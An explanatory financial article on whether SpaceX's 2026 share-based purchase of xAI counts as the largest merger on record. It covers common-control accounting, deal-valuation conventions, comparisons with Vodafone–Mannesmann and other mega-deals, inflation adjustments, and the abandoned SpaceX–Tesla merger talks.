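When one company buys another from an independent owner, it records the price it paid. It revalues the target's assets and debts as of the purchase date, and records any amount it paid above their net value as goodwill on its balance sheet. If the business later does worse than expected, the buyer may have to write down the goodwill and report a loss.

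Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX accounted for the merger as a reorganisation of businesses under common control rather than as an ordinary acquisition. It added xAI's assets and debts to its own at their existing book values and recorded no new goodwill.

SpaceX and xAI together had assets of $92.1 billion at the end of 2025. Even if xAI had owned all of those assets and owed nothing, an independent buyer paying $250 billion would have had to add at least $158 billion in goodwill or higher asset values.

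The 1,987 million xAI preferred shares that converted in the merger were worth about $150 billion at $75.46 each, but SpaceX recorded the conversion at $37.5 billion, roughly what investors had originally paid. It moved that amount from preferred stock to ordinary shareholders' equity, which is the main reason the group's equity rose from $2.6 billion to $34.5 billion in the March quarter.

The accounts contain $11.2 billion of goodwill for the AI business, but it predates the merger. It probably comes from Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, when the sellers were independent and the ordinary accounting rules applied.

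Common-control accounting also required SpaceX to restate its earlier results as if the companies had always been one. This turned a 2025 operating profit of $3.8 billion, from rockets and satellites alone, into an operating loss of $2.6 billion. After an ordinary purchase, xAI's losses would have counted only from 2 February 2026. The restated loss for 2023 includes a $3.8 billion write-down of intangible assets in the AI segment, although SpaceX owned neither X nor xAI at the time.

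This limits what readers can learn from the accounts about whether SpaceX overpaid. In its complaint about the offering documents, SOC Investment Group suggested an impairment test, which checks whether assets are still worth their book value. Besides the staff departures, it cited a March post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Such a test could lead SpaceX to write down the old goodwill or xAI's data centres, but it could not produce a loss measured against the $250 billion, because SpaceX never put that figure on its balance sheet.

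## Why is it counted as the largest merger ever?

Data companies rank mergers by what the buyer pays for the target. By the usual count, SpaceX paid $250 billion for xAI, about 23% more than the $203 billion recorded for Vodafone's purchase of Mannesmann in 2000. The $1.25 trillion in many headlines is the value of the combined company. Data companies disagree about whether the deal belongs in the rankings. Bloomberg and PitchBook counted it, Mergermarket left it out, and LSEG's quarterly figures seem to leave it out too.

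### How compilers measure a deal

Banks, law firms and newspapers take their merger rankings from a handful of data companies, including LSEG, Dealogic, Bloomberg and Mergermarket. These companies record a value for each deal, normally the total value of the cash and shares the buyer offers. The deal value covers only the part of the target that changes hands. When Verizon bought Vodafone's 45% stake in their American mobile business in 2013, the deal value was the $130 billion it paid for that stake.

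When a buyer pays in shares, compilers of merger rankings value the deal by multiplying the number of shares offered by their market price shortly before the companies announced the terms. They recalculate if the buyer improves its offer, but not if the share price later changes. The SpaceX shares issued for xAI were worth about $233 billion at the merger price and $299 billion at the June offering price, but the deal is still listed at $250 billion.

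Most of the confusion comes from the target's debt, which only some deal values include. IFR's *SpaceX purchase of xAI brings relief* (2026) gives the price of X in its 2025 sale to xAI as $45 billion. Without X's $12 billion of debt, the price is $33 billion.

The gap can be much wider. NextEra's offer for the American utility Dominion Energy in May 2026 was worth $66.8 billion according to the LSEG data in Cyprus Mail's *Global M&A hits record $2.8 trillion in first half of 2026* (2026), but $118.8 billion according to Mergermarket's *M&A Highlights 1H26* (2026). Neither source explains the difference. Debt is the likely reason, since utilities borrow heavily to build power stations and networks.

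### Why $1.25 trillion is the wrong figure

*Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger* (Philyaw and Curriden, 2026), published the day after the merger, described the $1.25 trillion in its headline as an enterprise valuation. That figure is the sum of two equity values, $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. Bloomberg was more careful, reporting that the deal "values the enlarged entity at $1.25 trillion".

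SpaceX's shareholders already owned the $1 trillion part of the combined value, and nobody bought it from them. Including the buyer's value would also produce strange rankings. In June SpaceX, then valued at $1.77 trillion by its offering price, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If the buyer's value counted, that purchase would outrank the xAI merger, although it cost about a quarter as much.

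The $1.25 trillion figure is the combined value of SpaceX and xAI, so it should be compared with the combined value of Vodafone and Mannesmann, roughly $365 billion. Comparing it with Mannesmann's $203 billion alone makes the new deal look six times as large as the old one. SpaceX and xAI would still come first in a consistent comparison, but mainly because SpaceX was so valuable before the merger.

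Some published lists mix the two methods. For example, the 2015 merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont often appears at $130 billion, the combined value of both companies.

### Vodafone's bid for Mannesmann

Mannesmann began as a German maker of steel tubes and moved into telecoms in the 1990s. By 1999 it controlled D2, one of Germany's two big mobile networks, and the Italian network Omnitel. Vodafone, a British mobile operator then called Vodafone AirTouch, owned minority stakes in both. Mannesmann and Vodafone were partners until October 1999, when Mannesmann agreed to buy Orange, one of Vodafone's competitors in Britain.

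Vodafone responded with an offer for Mannesmann itself. On 14 November it proposed 43.7 of its own shares for each Mannesmann share, but Mannesmann's chief executive, Klaus Esser, refused. Five days later Vodafone raised the offer to 53.7 shares, worth about €240, and took it directly to Mannesmann's shareholders. This made the bid hostile, meaning that it went ahead against the wishes of the target's management.

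Esser argued that Mannesmann was worth much more on its own, because it could sell fixed-line, mobile and internet services together across Europe. German politicians and trade unions also objected to the bid. But foreign investors held well over half of Mannesmann's shares, and they had little reason to protect a German company from a buyer who offered enough. Esser also hoped for an alliance with the French group Vivendi, but at the end of January 2000 Vivendi agreed to set up an internet business with Vodafone instead.

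The two sides settled on 3 February at 58.9646 Vodafone shares for each Mannesmann share, 35% more than the first proposal. Here is how the terms compare with SpaceX's:

| | Vodafone–Mannesmann | SpaceX–xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's shares for one target share | 58.9646 | 0.1433, pre-split |
| Target holders' part of the combined company | 49.5% | 20% |
| Target's management | opposed the bid for 81 days | agreed from the start |
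| Competition review | cleared with conditions | no conditions reported |

The exchange ratios don't measure the size of either deal. Vodafone had to offer many shares for each Mannesmann share because its own traded at only a few pounds and Mannesmann's at hundreds of euros. The ownership split is more informative because it reflects the companies' relative values. Vodafone was buying a company almost as valuable as itself, while SpaceX was buying one a quarter of its size.

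The European Commission cleared the takeover on 12 April 2000 on two conditions. Vodafone had to dispose of Orange, because it could not keep two competing networks in Britain, and it sold Orange to France Télécom later that year. It also had to give rival operators access to its European network for three years, so that they could offer cross-border services to their own customers.

Vodafone later concluded that it had paid too much. It wrote down the value of its German business by £19.4 billion in its accounts for the year to March 2006, and by another £6.7 billion the following year. Because SpaceX used common-control accounting for xAI, it has no comparable figure to write down.

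### Why Mannesmann's price varies from $180 billion to $203 billion

Mannesmann had about 518 million shares, so the final terms called for roughly 30.5 billion new Vodafone shares. At about £3.67 each, they were worth £112 billion, which is $179 billion at $1.60 to the pound and $184 billion at $1.64. Small differences in the date or exchange rate used are enough to explain why newspapers at the time gave figures between $180 billion and $183 billion.

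They do not explain the $203 billion figure. Vodafone's shares would have had to be about 13% more expensive to reach that total through the share price alone. Mannesmann's debts probably account for most of the extra $20 billion or so, since Mannesmann had paid for Orange partly in cash.

Lists also date the deal differently, some to 1999, when Vodafone made its first offer, and others to 2000, when Mannesmann accepted.

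### The largest deals

The table lists the five largest takeovers announced before 2025, using LSEG's values, and adds the xAI deal at $250 billion. It leaves out spin-offs and funding rounds.

| Deal | Announced | Payment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX–xAI | 2026 | shares, about 1% cash | $250 billion |
| Vodafone–Mannesmann | 1999 | shares | $203 billion |
| AOL–Time Warner | 2000 | shares | $165 billion |
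| Verizon–45% of Verizon Wireless | 2013 | cash and shares | $130 billion |
| AB InBev–SABMiller | 2015 | mostly cash | $101 billion |
| Royal Bank of Scotland and partners–ABN AMRO | 2007 | mostly cash | $98 billion |

The buyers in the three largest mergers all paid in shares. A company whose stock is expensive can make a very large purchase this way without raising cash, and both of the older deals came at the height of the dot-com boom.

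AOL, which sold internet access, agreed to buy the media group Time Warner in January 2000. Time Warner's shareholders received 1.5 shares of the new company for each of theirs and ended up with about 45% of it. AOL's share price fell before the merger closed a year later, leaving the payment worth little more than $100 billion. The combined company lost about $99 billion in 2002, mostly through write-downs, and spun off AOL in 2009.

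Vodafone's Mannesmann deal was clearly larger than AOL–Time Warner when both are measured the same way. Many lists put AOL–Time Warner at $182 billion, close to Mannesmann's $183 billion, but the AOL–Time Warner figure includes Time Warner's debt, while the Mannesmann figure leaves debt out.

### Does the xAI deal lead on every figure?

The headline margin of 23% probably compares xAI without its debts to Mannesmann with them. Matching the two measures widens the lead:

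| | Without debt | With debt |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX–xAI | $250 billion | about $260 billion |
| Vodafone–Mannesmann | $180 to $183 billion | about $203 billion |
| AOL–Time Warner | $165 billion | $182 billion |
| xAI's lead over Mannesmann | 37% to 39% | about 28% |

xAI's value including debt is an estimate, but even the low end of the range, $247 billion, is well above $203 billion. The $236 billion that SpaceX paid in shares and cash is also 16% above $203 billion.

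The lead depends much more on the price of SpaceX's shares. Vodafone's shares traded on the stock market every day, so compilers could value its offer at a price that outside investors were paying. SpaceX's $526.59 had no such backing. At the $421 that SpaceX had aimed for in its December share sale, the roughly 475 million pre-split shares behind the $250 billion would have been worth

475 million × $421 = $200 billion

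which is just short of Mannesmann's $203 billion. Measured consistently, xAI would still have led, by about 9% without debt and perhaps 3% with it.

The Series E price supports the higher number, since it values xAI at about $250 billion regardless of what a SpaceX share was worth. But a compiler that followed the usual rule of valuing the buyer's shares at their last independent price would have reported a figure much closer to the previous record.

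### Which compilers counted it

The claim that the merger was the largest on record spread through Reuters. Its February story, reprinted by KSL, cited LSEG data in the sentence comparing the xAI purchase with Mannesmann. The $203 billion figure for Mannesmann clearly came from LSEG, but the $250 billion figure for xAI came from an unnamed person, so Reuters may have made the comparison itself before LSEG decided how to treat the deal. IFR, a financial magazine, repeated both figures that week and called the acquisition the largest ever.

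LSEG appears to have excluded the merger from its later figures. The Global Legal Post's *Mega deals power Sullivan & Cromwell and Wachtell to summit* reports that LSEG's preliminary table credited Sullivan & Cromwell with just under $178 billion of deals from the start of the year to 24 March. The firm had advised xAI, so the $250 billion merger alone would have exceeded that total. The article also lists a $110 billion funding round at OpenAI as the biggest deal of the quarter so far.

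A Reuters story on LSEG's full-quarter data is consistent with this. In BNN Bloomberg's *Global M&A record first quarter sets the pace for further gains* (2026), four of the six largest deals are in AI: three parts of the OpenAI round and a $30 billion investment in Anthropic. SpaceX's purchase of xAI should have been a fifth AI deal on that list. Reuters later withdrew the claim of a record quarter, and in the corrected version Sakoui, Wu and Kopecki say only that deals exceeded $1.2 trillion.

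On the other side, SpaceX's law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026), reports that it came first in an LSEG table of "principal advisors" for the quarter and mentions the xAI merger among the deals responsible. LSEG may have added the merger after its preliminary count, or may use different rules for that table. However, the firm's total of more than $334 billion could come from Bloomberg, since the announcement covers both LSEG's and Bloomberg's rankings.

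Mergermarket's omission is easier to establish. By 23 March it had counted 17 deals of at least $10 billion, worth $414 billion in all, according to ION Analytics' *AI blockbuster deals surge as Middle East conflict tests dealmaker confidence* (2026). Four of them came to about $200 billion:

- **OpenAI's funding round:** $110 billion
- **The buyout of the power company AES:** $38.3 billion
- **Anthropic's funding round:** $30 billion
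- **Engie's purchase of UK Power Networks:** $21.4 billion

That leaves $214 billion for the other 13, too little to include xAI at $250 billion. Mergermarket's list for the first half of the year also omits the merger and ranks OpenAI's $122 billion funding round first. This is odd for a ranking of mergers, because investors in that round bought only about 15% of OpenAI, while SpaceX bought all of xAI.

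Bloomberg did count the deal. Bloomberg Law ranked Sullivan & Cromwell first in its quarterly table with $442.5 billion and Gibson Dunn second with $329.9 billion, and attributed their positions largely to the merger. Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Tops M&A Rankings for Global Dealmaking in Q1 2026* (2026) cites a Bloomberg total for the firm of more than $540 billion, three times its total in LSEG's preliminary table. The xAI deal cannot explain all of that difference, so Bloomberg and LSEG must also have treated other deals differently.

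PitchBook included the merger in its $1.6 trillion total for the quarter but labelled it a "related-party" acquisition, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Global M&A Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026 Despite Economic Challenges* (2026). S&P Global published two conflicting counts. *Global M&A by the Numbers* (2026) attributes nearly 30% of the quarter's $861.1 billion to SpaceX and xAI. Six days earlier, Elsberry and Khan (2026) had used S&P data to put the total value of the quarter's deals above $10 billion at $305.33 billion. March accounted for $98.77 billion of that, leaving about $207 billion for January and February, less than the value of the xAI deal alone.

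GlobalData probably left the merger out of its law-firm ranking. The top firm had $168.2 billion of deals, according to Private Banker International, so neither side's main lawyers can have received credit for this $250 billion deal. It is unclear whether Dealogic counted the merger. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A $3.2 trillion dealmaking frenzy is spurred by the AI economy* (2026) gives Dealogic's total for the first half of the year and discusses several large deals, but not this one.

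The compilers that omitted the merger do not explain why in these publications. Musk's control of both companies is a more likely reason than the lack of an officially announced price, since compilers often treat deals between companies under the same control as internal reorganisations. MergerLinks (2026), a deal database owned by the software company Datasite, does list the acquisition's financial terms as undisclosed. But SpaceX's offering documents had made the share terms public by June, and Mergermarket's list of 1 July still left the deal out.

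The press has not settled on a record holder either. In *A SpaceX-Tesla megamerger could benefit both companies and Elon Musk's personal fortune*, published in October, Condon (2026) still called the merger of Vodafone and Mannesmann the largest, at $354 billion after inflation. Condon expected a merger of SpaceX and Tesla to break that record because the two companies were then worth a combined $3.5 trillion. In *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, Berkowitz (2026) reported on 7 December that the merger would not happen.

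## Does the record hold on other measures?

The record holds in nominal dollars, but not after adjusting for inflation. Vodafone's purchase of Mannesmann cost about $390 billion in 2026 dollars, compared with $250 billion for xAI, and was far larger relative to the economy of its time. The record also depends on private valuations and on counting a deal between two companies Musk already controlled. No later merger has surpassed it. SpaceX and Tesla discussed one at least six times as large, but ended their talks on 7 December 2026.

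### After inflation

The usual way to adjust for inflation is to multiply the old price by the rise in the consumer price index, which tracks what American households pay for goods and services. The index stood at 169.8 in February 2000, when Mannesmann accepted Vodafone's terms, and at about 327 in February 2026. The calculation is

$203 billion × (327 ÷ 169.8) = $391 billion

so Mannesmann cost over half as much again as xAI. Here are the other large takeovers on the same basis:

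| Deal | Recorded value | In February 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Vodafone–Mannesmann | $203 billion | about $390 billion |
| AOL–Time Warner | $165 billion | about $320 billion |
| SpaceX–xAI | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| Verizon–45% of Verizon Wireless | $130 billion | about $180 billion |
| Royal Bank of Scotland and partners–ABN AMRO | $98 billion | about $155 billion |
| AB InBev–SABMiller | $101 billion | about $140 billion |

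xAI drops to third place. Treating debt consistently doesn't rescue it. Without debt, Mannesmann's $180 billion to $183 billion becomes roughly $350 billion, still well above $250 billion. Condon's inflation-adjusted figure of $354 billion probably starts from that lower price and dates the deal to 1999.

### Relative to the economy and the stock market

Consumer prices are an imperfect yardstick for companies, because economies and share prices have both grown faster than household bills. Measuring each deal against output and stock market value allows for that growth. The totals below are approximate, especially for 2026:

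| | Vodafone–Mannesmann | SpaceX–xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Deal value | $203 billion | $250 billion |
| US annual output | $10.3 trillion | about $32 trillion |
| Deal as a share of it | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| World annual output | about $34 trillion | about $125 trillion |
| Deal as a share of it | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| World stock market value | about $35 trillion | about $150 trillion |
| Deal as a share of it | 0.6% | 0.2% |

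The Mannesmann deal was two and a half times as large as the xAI deal relative to US output, and about three times as large on the two world measures. To match it, xAI would have had to cost between about $630 billion and $870 billion. Errors in the 2026 totals could not plausibly account for a difference that large.

At $250 billion, the xAI merger was still very large by the standards of 2026. LSEG counted about $3.9 trillion of deals worldwide in the first nine months of the year, including $993 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Quarter's *Global M&A slows sharply after record rush* (2026). The merger's value equals about 25% of the third-quarter total.

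### How reliable were the prices?

Mannesmann shareholders who accepted Vodafone's offer received publicly traded shares, which they could sell at close to the market price. Former xAI holders received shares that had no public market and whose price was set in a contract.

The best outside evidence for xAI's $250 billion valuation is the Series E price, but those investors bought less than a tenth of the company. That price also reflects only the views of buyers who accepted it. People who thought xAI was worth much less could stay out, whereas doubters who own a listed company's shares can sell them and push the price down.

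xAI's valuation would have had to be only 19% lower to fall below Mannesmann's $203 billion. That is a thin margin for a private company whose share price had doubled between one funding round and the next.

Stock market prices can also be poor guides to value, as Vodafone's later write-downs and the sharp swings in SpaceX's own shares since their listing suggest. SpaceX's market value passed $2.5 trillion on 15 June (The Straits Times, *SpaceX surges 20% in first full day of trading*, 2026). A month later the shares closed at $134, below the offering price for the first time (The Straits Times, *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price*, 2026). Even a public price that later proves far too high is better evidence for a ranking than a private valuation, because outsiders can verify it and trade at it.

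### Revaluing the payment at later prices

SpaceX issued about 2,217 million post-split shares for xAI. Since June, anyone can multiply that number by a market price:

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Value of the shares issued |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February, merger price | $105.32 | $233 billion |
| 11 June, offering price | $135.00 | $299 billion |
| 12 June, first day's close | $160.95 | $357 billion |
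| Mid-June, highest price | $225.64 | $500 billion |
| 5 August, close | $108.27 | $240 billion |
| 7 December, close | about $128 | about $284 billion |

The last price is an estimate. The shares were up 1.51% at $134 before the market opened on 7 December, which puts the previous close at about $132. They fell 2.89% during the day, according to Thesis9's *Why Did Tesla and SpaceX Call Off Their Merger?* (2026).

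The shares are worth more than $203 billion at every price in the table, and would fall below that only if SpaceX traded under about $92. They would exceed Mannesmann's inflation-adjusted $391 billion only at a price above $176, which SpaceX reached only briefly, in June.

Compilers want to record what the two sides agreed, so they do not revalue deals this way. Much of what moved SpaceX's shares after February had nothing to do with the merger terms, including the $75 billion raised in June and the contract to lease computers to Anthropic. A ranking that followed share prices would also change every day, and older deals would have to be revalued too. Vodafone issued 30.5 billion shares for Mannesmann, worth £112 billion when the companies agreed terms, but revaluing them at the mid-2002 price of around £1 would reduce the takeover to about £30 billion.

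### Should a deal between two Musk companies count?

The argument for leaving the merger out is that Musk controlled both companies before and after it. SpaceX accounts for it as a reorganisation for the same reason. A takeover price is normally evidence of a company's value because the buyer wants to pay less and the seller wants to receive more. Musk was on both sides, and he had little reason to care about the share exchange ratio because his stakes in the two companies were similar.

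He had even less reason to hold down the total, because doubling both valuations would have left the ratio unchanged. The main extra cost would have been paying staff a higher cash price, and cash was only about 1% of the payment. Compilers of merger records have good reason to be wary of such deals, because a controlling owner could set a record at almost no extra cost.

There is a precedent for separating mergers of companies under common control from other takeovers. In 2017 the Chinese government merged two of its energy companies, Shenhua Group and China Guodian, which had combined assets of $278 billion. The deal seldom appears in lists of the largest takeovers. The $278 billion is the value of the companies' assets, not a purchase price, and the state owned both companies throughout.

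By comparison, xAI is a harder case because the merger changed what outside investors owned. At the merger values, xAI's outside holders gave up 41% of xAI, worth about $102 billion, and gained 10% of the old SpaceX, worth $100 billion. Most of what they gave up went to SpaceX's other shareholders. If the exchange ratio was wrong, either group could gain or lose a great deal.

One compromise is to count only the part of xAI that came from outsiders. Musk's stake was worth about $122 billion and SpaceX already owned $4 billion, which leaves

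$250 billion − $122 billion − $4 billion = $124 billion

Compilers already treat partial purchases such as Verizon Wireless this way. Vodafone had no controlling shareholder with a large stake in Mannesmann, so the figure for that deal hardly changes. By this measure xAI ranks fourth, behind Mannesmann, Time Warner and Verizon Wireless.

PitchBook's "related-party" label is better than excluding the merger or listing it at $250 billion without comment. Excluding it would ignore about $100 billion of exchanged ownership, while an unlabeled listing would mislead readers into assuming that two independent parties bargained over the price.

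### Has a later deal passed it?

No merger agreed since February has come close in size. The largest include Paramount Skydance's $111 billion purchase of the media group Warner Bros. Discovery and the chipmaker Marvell's $102.5 billion offer for Lumentum, which makes optical components. NextEra's offer for Dominion Energy is worth $118.8 billion by the higher of its two published values. All three are less than half as large as the xAI deal.

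A proposed merger of SpaceX and Tesla came nearest to replacing the SpaceX–xAI deal as the largest on record. On 20 October, Musk confirmed that both companies had formed special committees to consider a combination. In November, according to Stocktwits' *TSLA Stock Sinks After Merger Talks With SpaceX Collapse Over Valuation*, The Wall Street Journal reported that they were nearing an all-stock deal in which SpaceX would acquire Tesla. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told investors on 3 December that the two sides had not reached an agreement, and they abandoned the talks four days later.

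*Tesla and SpaceX call off merger talks after failing to agree* (Associated Press, 2026) cites a securities filing that names valuation among the disputed terms. Stumpf's *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* quotes SpaceX's own filing, which gives "price and other terms" as the reason the talks failed. Neither company published the figures it had proposed.

Headlines put the deal at $3.5 trillion, which repeats the mistake of calling the xAI merger a $1.25 trillion deal. At the last close before the talks ended, SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion and Tesla $1.62 trillion, according to Almazora (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger talks collapse as valuation gap sinks megadeal*. A compiler would have recorded only the price of Tesla. CNBC reported that the two sides had discussed a premium of 10% to 30% over Tesla's share price, according to Thesis9, while analysts at the research firm Yorkville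 Ives thought Tesla's holders needed more than $475 a share. If SpaceX had paid in shares at those market values, the result would have been:

| Premium over Tesla's last close | Price of Tesla | Tesla holders' part of the combined company |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.62 trillion | 48% |
| 10% | $1.78 trillion | 50% |
| About 16%, or $475 a share | $1.87 trillion | 51% |
| 30% | $2.11 trillion | 54% |

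Any of these prices would have exceeded Mannesmann's on every measure above. Even $1.62 trillion is more than four times Mannesmann's inflation-adjusted price and about 5% of US output. Both companies also had public share prices, and Musk did not control Tesla.

The table also suggests why the talks failed. A premium much above 10% would have left SpaceX's shareholders with less than half of the combined company, although SpaceX was the larger of the two. *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Tesla's shares rose nearly 14% after Musk confirmed the talks, while SpaceX's fell about 6%. Together, these moves raised the number of SpaceX shares needed for one Tesla share by about 21%, before any premium.

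Musk holds only about a fifth of Tesla's votes, and he stayed out of the negotiations because of his conflict of interest. He also said a merger would need the support of half of all Tesla shares, with unvoted shares counted in the total. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, argued that Tesla's committee was able to refuse because Musk no longer controls the company. By contrast, Musk was xAI's only director, which strengthens the case for labelling the price of its merger with SpaceX as one set between related parties.

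Price may not have been the only obstacle. Regulators would probably have examined the deal closely, since Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai and SpaceX is a major Pentagon contractor, as The Straits Times' *Tesla, SpaceX call off merger talks after valuation deadlock* (2026) points out. Analysts at William Blair thought the committees had probably doubted that regulators would approve the deal, but neither company gave that as a reason.

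Both companies have dissolved their committees, and Tesla has dismissed its committee's advisers, so a new attempt would have to start over. Jon McNeill, a former Tesla president, told CNBC that the two sides might try again in about six months.
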